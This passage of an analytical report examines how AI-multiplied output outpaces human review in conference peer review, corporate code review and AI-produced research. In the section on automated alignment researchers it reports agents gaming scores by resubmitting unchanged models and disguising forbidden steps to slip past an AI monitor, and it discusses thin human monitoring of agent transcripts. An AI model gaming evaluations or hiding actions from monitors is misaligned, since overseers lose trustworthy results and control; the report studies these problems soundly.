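Counting mistakes can also create an apparent surge. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, reported in his February 2026 blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* that arXiv submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had almost doubled. In an update, he said he may have counted papers by the date of their latest revision. By original submission date, January's total rose from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026, or 13%, after a rise of 9% the year before. So at the start of 2026, submissions in at least one arXiv field were growing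 much more slowly than in AI research.

The editors of *Organization Science* used software that detects AI-written text and found that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal. The result links AI-written text with weaker papers, but the software only detects such text and can't show whether an author would have submitted the same study without AI.

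Competition and AI together lead some new authors to submit papers. 侯 describes Chinese computing students who believe they need several papers to get a good postgraduate place. Han Xiaoguang, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, interviewed one who had just begun his third year and had already submitted a paper to ICLR as first author. The student couldn't clearly explain what problem the paper addressed or what was new about it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the work had taken two months. On 16 October, Han and more than 100 colleagues called on universities to stop judging applicants by how many papers they had. Many students replied that they could not slow down while their competitors kept publishing.

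In the balance condition, students like this one increase both S and A but lower f. The drop in f can ease within a few years if they learn to referee. A rise in submissions per author lasts as long as the tools that make it possible, and better tools would increase submissions per author further.

### Compulsory reviewing by authors

The most direct way to restore the balance between papers and reviewers is to make authors review. ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 require anyone who is on three or more papers to review at least six. Every paper also needs an author who has published at one of the listed conferences or journals and is registered to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors has published at those venues. Authors on three or more papers who don't finish their reviews on time risk having their own papers rejected.

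These minimums fall short of the balance condition. A team with one paper comes close, since it supplies three reviews and uses about four. A senior researcher on 20 papers can meet the requirement for all of them with six reviews, although the papers use about 80. The co-authors don't have to review if they are on only one or two papers each. Reviewers may do more than the minimum, but the rule requires the fewest reviews per paper from the largest groups.

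ICML has a similar rule for authors with four or more papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the conference may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job. Much of that penalty falls on co-authors, who may be students with a single paper and no control over the reviewer. ICML also gives free registration to the best quarter of reviewers. Requiring people to review raises the number of reviews more reliably than their quality, because a reluctant referee can rush or hand the work to an AI system.

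### Limits on papers without a qualified reviewer

At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, so authors on the other 80% would have to provide five reviews per paper for every submission to get four. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one paper without a qualified co-author and at most 20 papers in total. If an author exceeds either limit, the organizers reject the extra papers at random.

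The ICLR program chairs say that a quarter of the 2026 papers with no author on the reviewing committee never got a full review, and that the rest were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the committee. The quarter must include papers that ICLR left out of its published total. Otherwise it would come to about 980 papers, more than the 779 that the conference reports rejecting without review. The chairs also stress that many of the papers with no author on the committee were excellent.

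The limit therefore denies some good newcomers a chance. The chairs say it may also hurt established researchers from other disciplines, who don't count as qualified if they published elsewhere, and junior researchers, who may have several good papers waiting after poor reviews in earlier rounds. Anyone in these groups can get around the limit by adding a qualified co-author who did none of the work, and the chairs ask people to report offers of such co-authorship.

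The limits will probably remove only a small share of submissions. In 2026, about 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted more than one such paper. Since each author may still submit one, the limit would have removed only part of that 8%. The cap of 20 would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors. The chairs expected many more papers without a reviewer in 2027, so the limits may remove more this time, but submissions have almost tripled.

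### arXiv's monthly cap

arXiv's cap of two submissions a month counts only the person who uploads the paper. Five co-authors who take turns can still submit ten papers a month, while someone who works alone can submit two. Rejected papers count as well, since moderators have to look at them. The Insider reports that arXiv calls the cap temporary, and that its editorial advisory chair, Thomas Dietterich, blames a fairly small share of authors for many of the poor papers. If he is right, the cap can help a lot without affecting most people. It falls hardest on productive researchers without co-authors and on group members who usually upload for everyone.

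Since May 2026, arXiv has also banned authors for a year if their papers contain obvious signs of unchecked AI text. After the ban, they must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed outlet before arXiv will take it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. This shifts the checking from arXiv's moderators, who spend minutes on a paper, to journals' referees, who spend hours.

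### Rejection before review

Journals increasingly reject papers before sending them to referees, a practice known as desk rejection. Hansen reports that editors now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. If an editor spends half an hour rejecting a paper that would otherwise get three eight-hour reviews, the journal saves referees 24 hours of work. The saving across science is smaller when the author sends the paper to another journal. The author also gets no advice on how to improve the paper.

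Careful screening takes more than half an hour. In 2026, ICLR used software to look for references to papers that don't exist. The software raised many false alarms, so area chairs checked the flagged references and program chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. This protected honest authors but took time from the senior people who were hardest to replace.

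Some journals now reject papers without finding fault in them. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, quotes a letter in which a journal told him and his co-authors that it couldn't consider their paper because its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months, but this did not entitle him to a review of his own paper. At three reviews per submission, 13 reviews would cover four papers under the balance condition.

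## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

Software companies keep much better records of review than journals do. Journals can only estimate how long referees spend on a paper, and they rarely learn what the referees missed. A software company's code repository logs every proposed change, who reviewed it, what the reviewers wrote and whether anyone later undid the change. These logs show in detail how review suffers when AI raises each programmer's output.

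### Testers and inspections before AI

Large software companies once employed many people whose main job was testing. InfoQ (2009) cites a book that put Microsoft's ratio at one developer per tester, and an informal conference poll in which the most common answer was three developers per tester. A Microsoft tester wrote on the company's developer site that some groups had nearly as many testers as developers, while others had two or three developers per tester. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, two developers per tester was common at Microsoft until around 2014.

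Google had far fewer testers per developer. Google (2011) explained on its testing blog that developers tested their own work and testers mainly supplied the tools and procedures. The two companies' ratios therefore reflect who did the testing more than how much testing the code got.

People can also find faults by reading code. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection, in which a small team with set roles goes through a program together. Teams that read faster catch fewer defects, so if the amount of code doubles, a team has to spend twice as long on it or miss more of them.

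Most software teams now use a lighter form of review. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it when they have time, comment on particular lines and approve or reject it. The reviewers are mostly developers with their own code to write, so code review, like peer review, depends on producers to check one another's work.

### The company and its target

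*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an unnamed mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

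The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Pressure to meet the target could also have raised output. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they first used AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests to 26 on adopting AI, while coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be an 18% increase (26/22) instead of 30%. The comparison covered 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the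 tools' logs, never did.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. By the main estimate, AI had raised output per developer by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Other statistical methods gave average gains over the period of 14% to 42%. AI may therefore explain only part of the doubling, but reviewers had to deal with the whole increase.

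### Twice the load on each reviewer

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Each active developer opened 2.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of active developers must also have grown about 1.5 times. The ratio of reviewers to developers (R/P) therefore hardly changed. In the formula R/P = qkt/H, output per producer (q) doubled, so either reviewers had to give more hours (H), or the number of reviews per item (k) or the time per review (t) had to fall.

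The count of pull requests understates the extra reading. Each developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. Since the numbers of developers and reviewers grew at about the same rate, each reviewer had about 2.4 times as many lines to read.

The share of pull requests that a human other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at roughly half of all pull requests. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

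The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, assuming that the starting shares applied in early 2025.

| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026, for every 100 in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

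People reviewed more pull requests than before. They also commented on more of them, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Three commented reviews can't have filled much of a developer's month. Reviewing was probably limited by how much time developers were willing to take from their own coding, and the company's target counted merged pull requests but not reviews. A reviewer may read a sound change closely and have nothing to add, so approval without a comment doesn't prove that the review was careless. The logs record who approved a change but not how long they spent reading it.

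AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person therefore seems to have fallen for both kinds.

### Longer delays for careful review

Reviews also took longer. After June 2025, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for their first human review than similar-sized ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from that review to a final decision. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision, so rework probably doesn't explain the delay. AI-written changes may have been harder to understand than other changes of the same size.

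The slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first saved change to merging at the worst point in 2025. This figure then fell because more changes bypassed careful review, partly through a system that approved some of them automatically. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026.

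The company therefore reviewed a smaller share of its code, and less thoroughly, and accepted some delay. It could hardly limit the amount of code coming in for review, because it wanted more.

### Whether the lost review mattered

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if the lost reviews had been stopping a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their effort on repairs.

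Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary. Even before the surge, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and skipping such a review does no harm if the reviewer would have found nothing. Automated tests and AI reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people used to find.

However, these measures could easily miss slow or rare damage. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer were also up 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. It's unclear from the data whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

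Rare failures would barely affect the revert rate. Suppose lighter review lets one more change in 1,000 cause a serious failure. Even if developers revert all of these changes, the revert rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss amid monthly variation. But a company that merges 10,000 changes a month would have ten extra serious failures in that time. Code that gradually becomes harder to understand may take years to cause trouble, and the data end ten months after the company set its target.

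The flat rates are good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults. He and colleagues claim no more than that, and they say they cannot rule out harm to quality. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers closely review a random sample of the changes that no human had read.

The study has other limits. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so they may have changed how they worked for other reasons at the same time. The changes in review are trends at one company, with no similar company for comparison. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case for AI because of its unlimited tool budget, strong push for adoption and many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A company that mostly maintains old code may therefore see a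 much smaller rise in review load.

### Reviewers' own accounts

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found similar strain at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and analysed survey responses from 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Some 47% said they were less thorough than they wanted to be more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who struggled with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

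The interviews suggest that AI can also increase the time a sound review takes. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely. One interviewee said this no longer worked, and that every pull request now needed the scrutiny once reserved for an intern's. A reviewer can't tell from the author's reputation how well the author checked what the AI wrote. In the survey, 49% of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes than before, and 26% said less often. In the review formula, the closer reading raises t while AI also raises q.

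Developers who had tried using AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, probably because the most overloaded developers had the strongest reason to try it. Most who used it still thought it made their reviews better and faster.

The measure respondents most often picked as helpful was having authors review their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague. This moves checking back to the producer, as did the wartime rules that made suppliers pay for bad lots. Newman and colleagues asked whether developers found the measure helpful but did not test whether it reduced faults.

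Human review of AI-written changes may have become more common in open-source software. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

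That result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests had no independent reviewer. AI-written code gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer. He and colleagues excluded authors' checks of their own pull requests, so developers may have carefully read some of the AI-written changes in the "no human review" group before submitting them.

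### More code than finished software

A pull request is an intermediate product, so doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

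| Output per developer | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also rose in major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing pull requests or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that human work. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

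[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ (theta) is the percentage gain in the next stage's output from a 1% gain in the earlier one, starting from the original level. With θ = 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and so would an unlimited amount. After the first doubling, more code is worth very little unless people also do more of the work that follows.

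The human work in the model includes design, coordination and deciding when to release as well as review, so the model doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is review. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from how the gains shrink and didn't measure how long reviewers spent. AI agents tend to write longer code, so the figure for lines probably overstates how much more work developers did.

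### From software to research

Software companies can cut human review with less risk than most research organizations because they have other ways to catch and undo mistakes. Automated tests can run on every change, users complain when a program stops working, and developers can often restore the old version within minutes. Many research results have no comparable test. If nobody repeats the work, a wrong result can stay in use for years, and other researchers may build on it in the meantime. A flat retraction rate would therefore be even weaker evidence that an organization could safely cut review than a flat revert rate would be.

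Research referees are likely to respond to overload in much the same way. They too review alongside their own work, and approving a paper with a few words is quicker than examining its methods. If AI doubled each researcher's output and the organization rewarded only finished papers, there would probably be more cursory approvals and more work that nobody else had read. A count of papers would show the gain in speed, but to detect the loss of scrutiny the organization would also have to track the share of papers reviewed, the written criticism they received and how long they waited for review.

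Some research work is enough like software to allow the same savings. Researchers can write automated tests for analysis code and run simulations on cases with known answers. These tests can't establish whether an experiment measures what its authors claim or whether their conclusion follows. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. A research organization short of reviewers could make a similar shift by using tests to check more of the code and reserving its experts' time for methods and conclusions.

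## AI-produced research and the supply of human experts

In some research projects, AI agents now choose the methods, run the experiments and write up the results. The expert time this work needs depends largely on how much of it automatic tests can verify.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave part of this work to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten already had benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule).

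For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then looked for a way to train the failure out of a small model. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and wrote the code. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that it matched the paper. After approval, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The five agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

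The score measures how much a method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, for example, closes half the gap. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a measure of success. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

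For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would overstate its method's performance by about 8 points. The gains on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods work.

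The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have inspected by rerunning them. Reviewing each method three times at 8 hours per review, as in the base case, would have taken about 38,400 hours. If each reviewer gave 200 hours a year, finishing in a year would have required 192 reviewers, nearly seven times the number of people who took part in the human comparison.

Benchmarks and AI monitors did most of the checking instead. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that, in another version of the study, a later scan flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step so the monitor would miss it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.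 The scan also used Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed cheating that the model is bad at recognizing.

The 1,601 methods were much less varied than one might expect from so many. Of the methods on sycophancy, 98% used the same basic training approach. An expert could review these methods together, but a flaw in the shared approach would affect nearly all of them.

People had also done some of the hardest work before the agents started, by deciding which failures mattered and building the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that such benchmarks can measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark yet, so somebody has to notice it and work out how to measure it.

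Agents have done worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that judging such work may require one of the few people who have already studied the same question.

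### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

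A single 8-hour review would take longer than producing the result. Three such reviews of every manuscript would take about 17,300 hours, a year's work for 87 referees at 200 hours each. Hard proofs can take experts far longer than 8 hours to check, so the real requirement is probably much higher.

One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that two others relied on. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, which is a lower limit on the share with faults because it counts only those found within a day.

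Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems. Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

That November article also collects mathematicians' opinions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at did better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes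 a senior colleague who couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems.

These are early impressions from people who had read only a small part of the release, so they can't show what share of the results is correct. An unintelligible proof may be correct, but it takes longer to review.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

OpenAI included proofs in Lean with many of the papers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. By late November, these proofs covered about 42% of the main results. If a proof passes, reviewers don't have to check it for wrong signs or missing cases.

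Formal verification can save an enormous amount of reading. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Around 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text they generated. A Lean proof of the right statement makes almost all that reading unnecessary for judging whether the result is true.

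Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Lean file mistakenly defined every odd number as prime, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, as in 10 = 1 + 9. The computer would correctly accept the proof, but the real conjecture would remain open.

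Checking definitions takes much less time than checking a whole proof. In August, OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten results with Lean proofs, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of the arguments and focus on whether each formal statement matches the intended question.

Lean can't establish whether a result is new or credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later changed this wording. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Correctness is also what Lean checks best, so experts still have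 to judge the disputed questions of novelty and credit.

Results without a formal proof need expert review for correctness too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier set of ten research problems, says that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October. Experts could then have started with the papers that needed the least of their time.

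Most other research has nothing like Lean. A computer can confirm that a drug trial's statistics follow from its data, but it can't tell from the data file whether nurses measured the patients correctly.

### Thousands of agents inside AI companies

The largest volume of AI-produced research is probably inside the companies that build the models. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure activity, not how many finished results the agents delivered.

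Even light supervision of so many agents would take a large staff. Spending six minutes a day supervising each of 30,000 agents would take 3,000 hours a day, or 375 people working 8 hours each. At OpenAI, if reviewing a day of agent work took a tenth of a day, each researcher would spend more than half their time on review.

The published figures on human review at Anthropic concern safety. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for possible harmful behaviour, and people examine about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the flagging rate that people examine at most about one in a million of all transcripts this way. Coverage for research quality is probably much higher, because researchers also read what their own agents produce, but the company has published no comparable figure.

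Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that an agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. This work still depends on human reviewers, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how closely they read the output.

### How fast the supply of experts can grow

Chen and colleagues' 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. All had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the ten failures. That gives a rough minimum for training a reviewer in a young field. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better, so some work may need reviewers with more experience.

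The number of alignment researchers depends on who qualifies, and an older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that it was far smaller than outsiders assumed. If the field has 1,000 people able to review, spread evenly over Chen's ten failures, and each gives 200 hours a year, then each failure has 100 reviewers and 20,000 hours of review time a year. At 24 hours per method, that is enough to review about 830 methods. Chen's agents produced about 160 methods per failure in roughly two days, so five agents could fill those reviewers' hours for the year in about ten days.

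Experts have to train new experts, which limits how fast their number can grow. If each expert trains m people at a time, training takes T years and nobody leaves, the number grows each year by

g = (1 + m)^(1/T) − 1.

If each expert trains one person at a time and training takes three years, the number of experts doubles every three years, which is growth of 26% a year. If training takes five years, growth falls to 15%, and each expert would need two trainees to bring it back to 25%. If 5% of experts leave each year, growth with three-year training drops from 26% to about 20%. Sustaining 25% growth therefore requires nearly every expert to teach all the time.

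Teaching also takes time that experts could spend on reviews. If they spend half their 200 hours on trainees, the field has half its review capacity until the first trainees finish.

Choosing the right question may be the hardest skill to teach. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment work by how easily AI can take it over. He expected AI to do nearly all well-specified work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect it, within 18 months, to replace human judgement in turning a vague worry into a precise question or deciding which lines of research matter. He recommends hiring senior researchers with good judgement instead of people who mainly carry out experiments.

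That advice makes sense for a single employer, but it could slow the training of new experts across the field. Many researchers learn to judge experiments by running them as juniors. If AI takes over that work, the field will need another way to train reviewers.

Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and the human ideas did not improve the results. This does not clearly count against Africa, because people had already turned the worries into precise questions by building the benchmarks, which Africa thinks is the hard step.

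### Coverage at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the output

In the base case, 1,000 researchers write 2,000 papers a year, which take 48,000 hours to review. If all the researchers can review and each gives 200 hours a year, the organization has 200,000 hours available, enough to review about four times as many papers.

The table shows what happens if AI multiplies output once and the total then stays level. Each reviewed paper still gets three 8-hour reviews. The last column assumes that the number of reviewers grows by 25% a year.

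| Output | Papers a year | Review hours needed | Coverage at first | Years to full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20,000 | 480,000 | 42% | 4 |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 4.8 million | 4% | 14 |
| 1,000 times | 2 million | 48 million | 0.4% | 25 |

If available reviewing hours grow 25% a year, they match the hours needed after ln(hours needed / hours available) / ln(1.25) years. For ten times the output, this is ln(2.4) / ln(1.25), or 3.9 years. About 32,000 papers would go unreviewed in that time, more than a year and a half of output, and reviewers would need still more time to clear the backlog.

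If output also keeps growing by 10% a year after the jump, full coverage takes about 7, 25 and 43 years. If output grows as fast as the number of reviewers, coverage never recovers.

The organization could also keep reviewing every paper, but less thoroughly. At ten times the output, one review per paper instead of three would take 160,000 hours, which is within capacity, but would miss the errors that only the second or third reviewer would have found. At 100 times the output, reviewers would have one hour per paper, and at 1,000 times they would have six minutes, enough to read an abstract and look at a graph or two.

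An organization can therefore manage a tenfold rise in research output if it starts with spare review capacity, accepts lighter review for a few years and trains people quickly. With a hundredfold rise, no realistic rate of training could supply enough reviewers within a decade, so most output must go without expert review or need much less of it.

### The limit on speed

Review also limits how fast a single project can finish, however few projects there are. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with many processors, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If human review takes a share r of a project's original time and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes

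1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times as fast.

| Share of time spent on human review | Other work 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a project takes 100 days and 10 of them are human review, doing the rest instantly would cut it to 10 days, a tenfold speedup. If AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days, so any further increase in AI speed saves less than one day.

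If the organization's reviewers were already busy all year, instant production would not increase the number of reviewed projects. The tenfold limit applies only while reviewers can start each project as soon as it arrives.

Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If all this waiting delayed the work, an AI that responded instantly would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. Some of the waiting probably doesn't delay the work, since a person can leave one session open while working on another.

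Faster production makes cutting review more tempting. In the 100-day project, halving the review time saves 5% of the total time at first, but doubles the speed once production is instant. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition between AI companies to push them towards removing people from the process for this reason.

### Reading only the conclusions that matter

The coverage figures assume that every paper deserves a full review. That is easy to dispute, because scientists have always produced failed experiments, abandoned drafts and papers that hardly anyone reads. If people act on only one result in 100, experts can review that one and ignore the rest.

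Chen and colleagues' study fits this argument. The agents tried 1,601 methods, but people need to examine only the best method for each failure before using it. Fully reviewing ten methods would take 240 hours, compared with about 38,400 hours for all of them. Likewise, people can use a verified proof without reading everything the agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

But someone has to find the results worth reading. OpenAI published a roughly 40-page list of summaries, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that just going through it was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof.

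Suppose that, in the base case, a reviewer spends 15 minutes deciding whether a paper deserves a full review. At 100 times the output, this selection would take 50,000 hours, a quarter of the total available. The remaining 150,000 hours would be enough to review 6,250 papers, about 3% of output. At 1,000 times, selection alone would take 500,000 hours, more than twice what the reviewers have. They would then need an automatic filter, or would have to wait to review a paper until someone wanted to use its results.

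Waiting to review a result until someone uses it takes no reviewer time before then, and it suits results that people knowingly act on. It works less well when AI agents build on one another's findings, because a wrong result can influence many later experiments before any person relies on one of them.

A filter can also discard the wrong papers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The test can reveal a weak filter, but only for the kinds of flaw the testers plant.

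The evidence beneath a conclusion also needs checking. Suppose an important conclusion depends on 100 experiments, each with a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If one is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking all 100 at 24 hours each takes 2,400 hours, so the whole organization could check about 80 such conclusions a year.

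That is a worst case, because many conclusions survive one bad experiment and several conclusions often share the same evidence, which reviewers need to check only once. OpenAI's sign error affected three papers, so finding it once showed that all three were faulty. To save time in this way, reviewers need a reliable record of which results depend on which. OpenAI has said that its future releases should describe these dependencies better.

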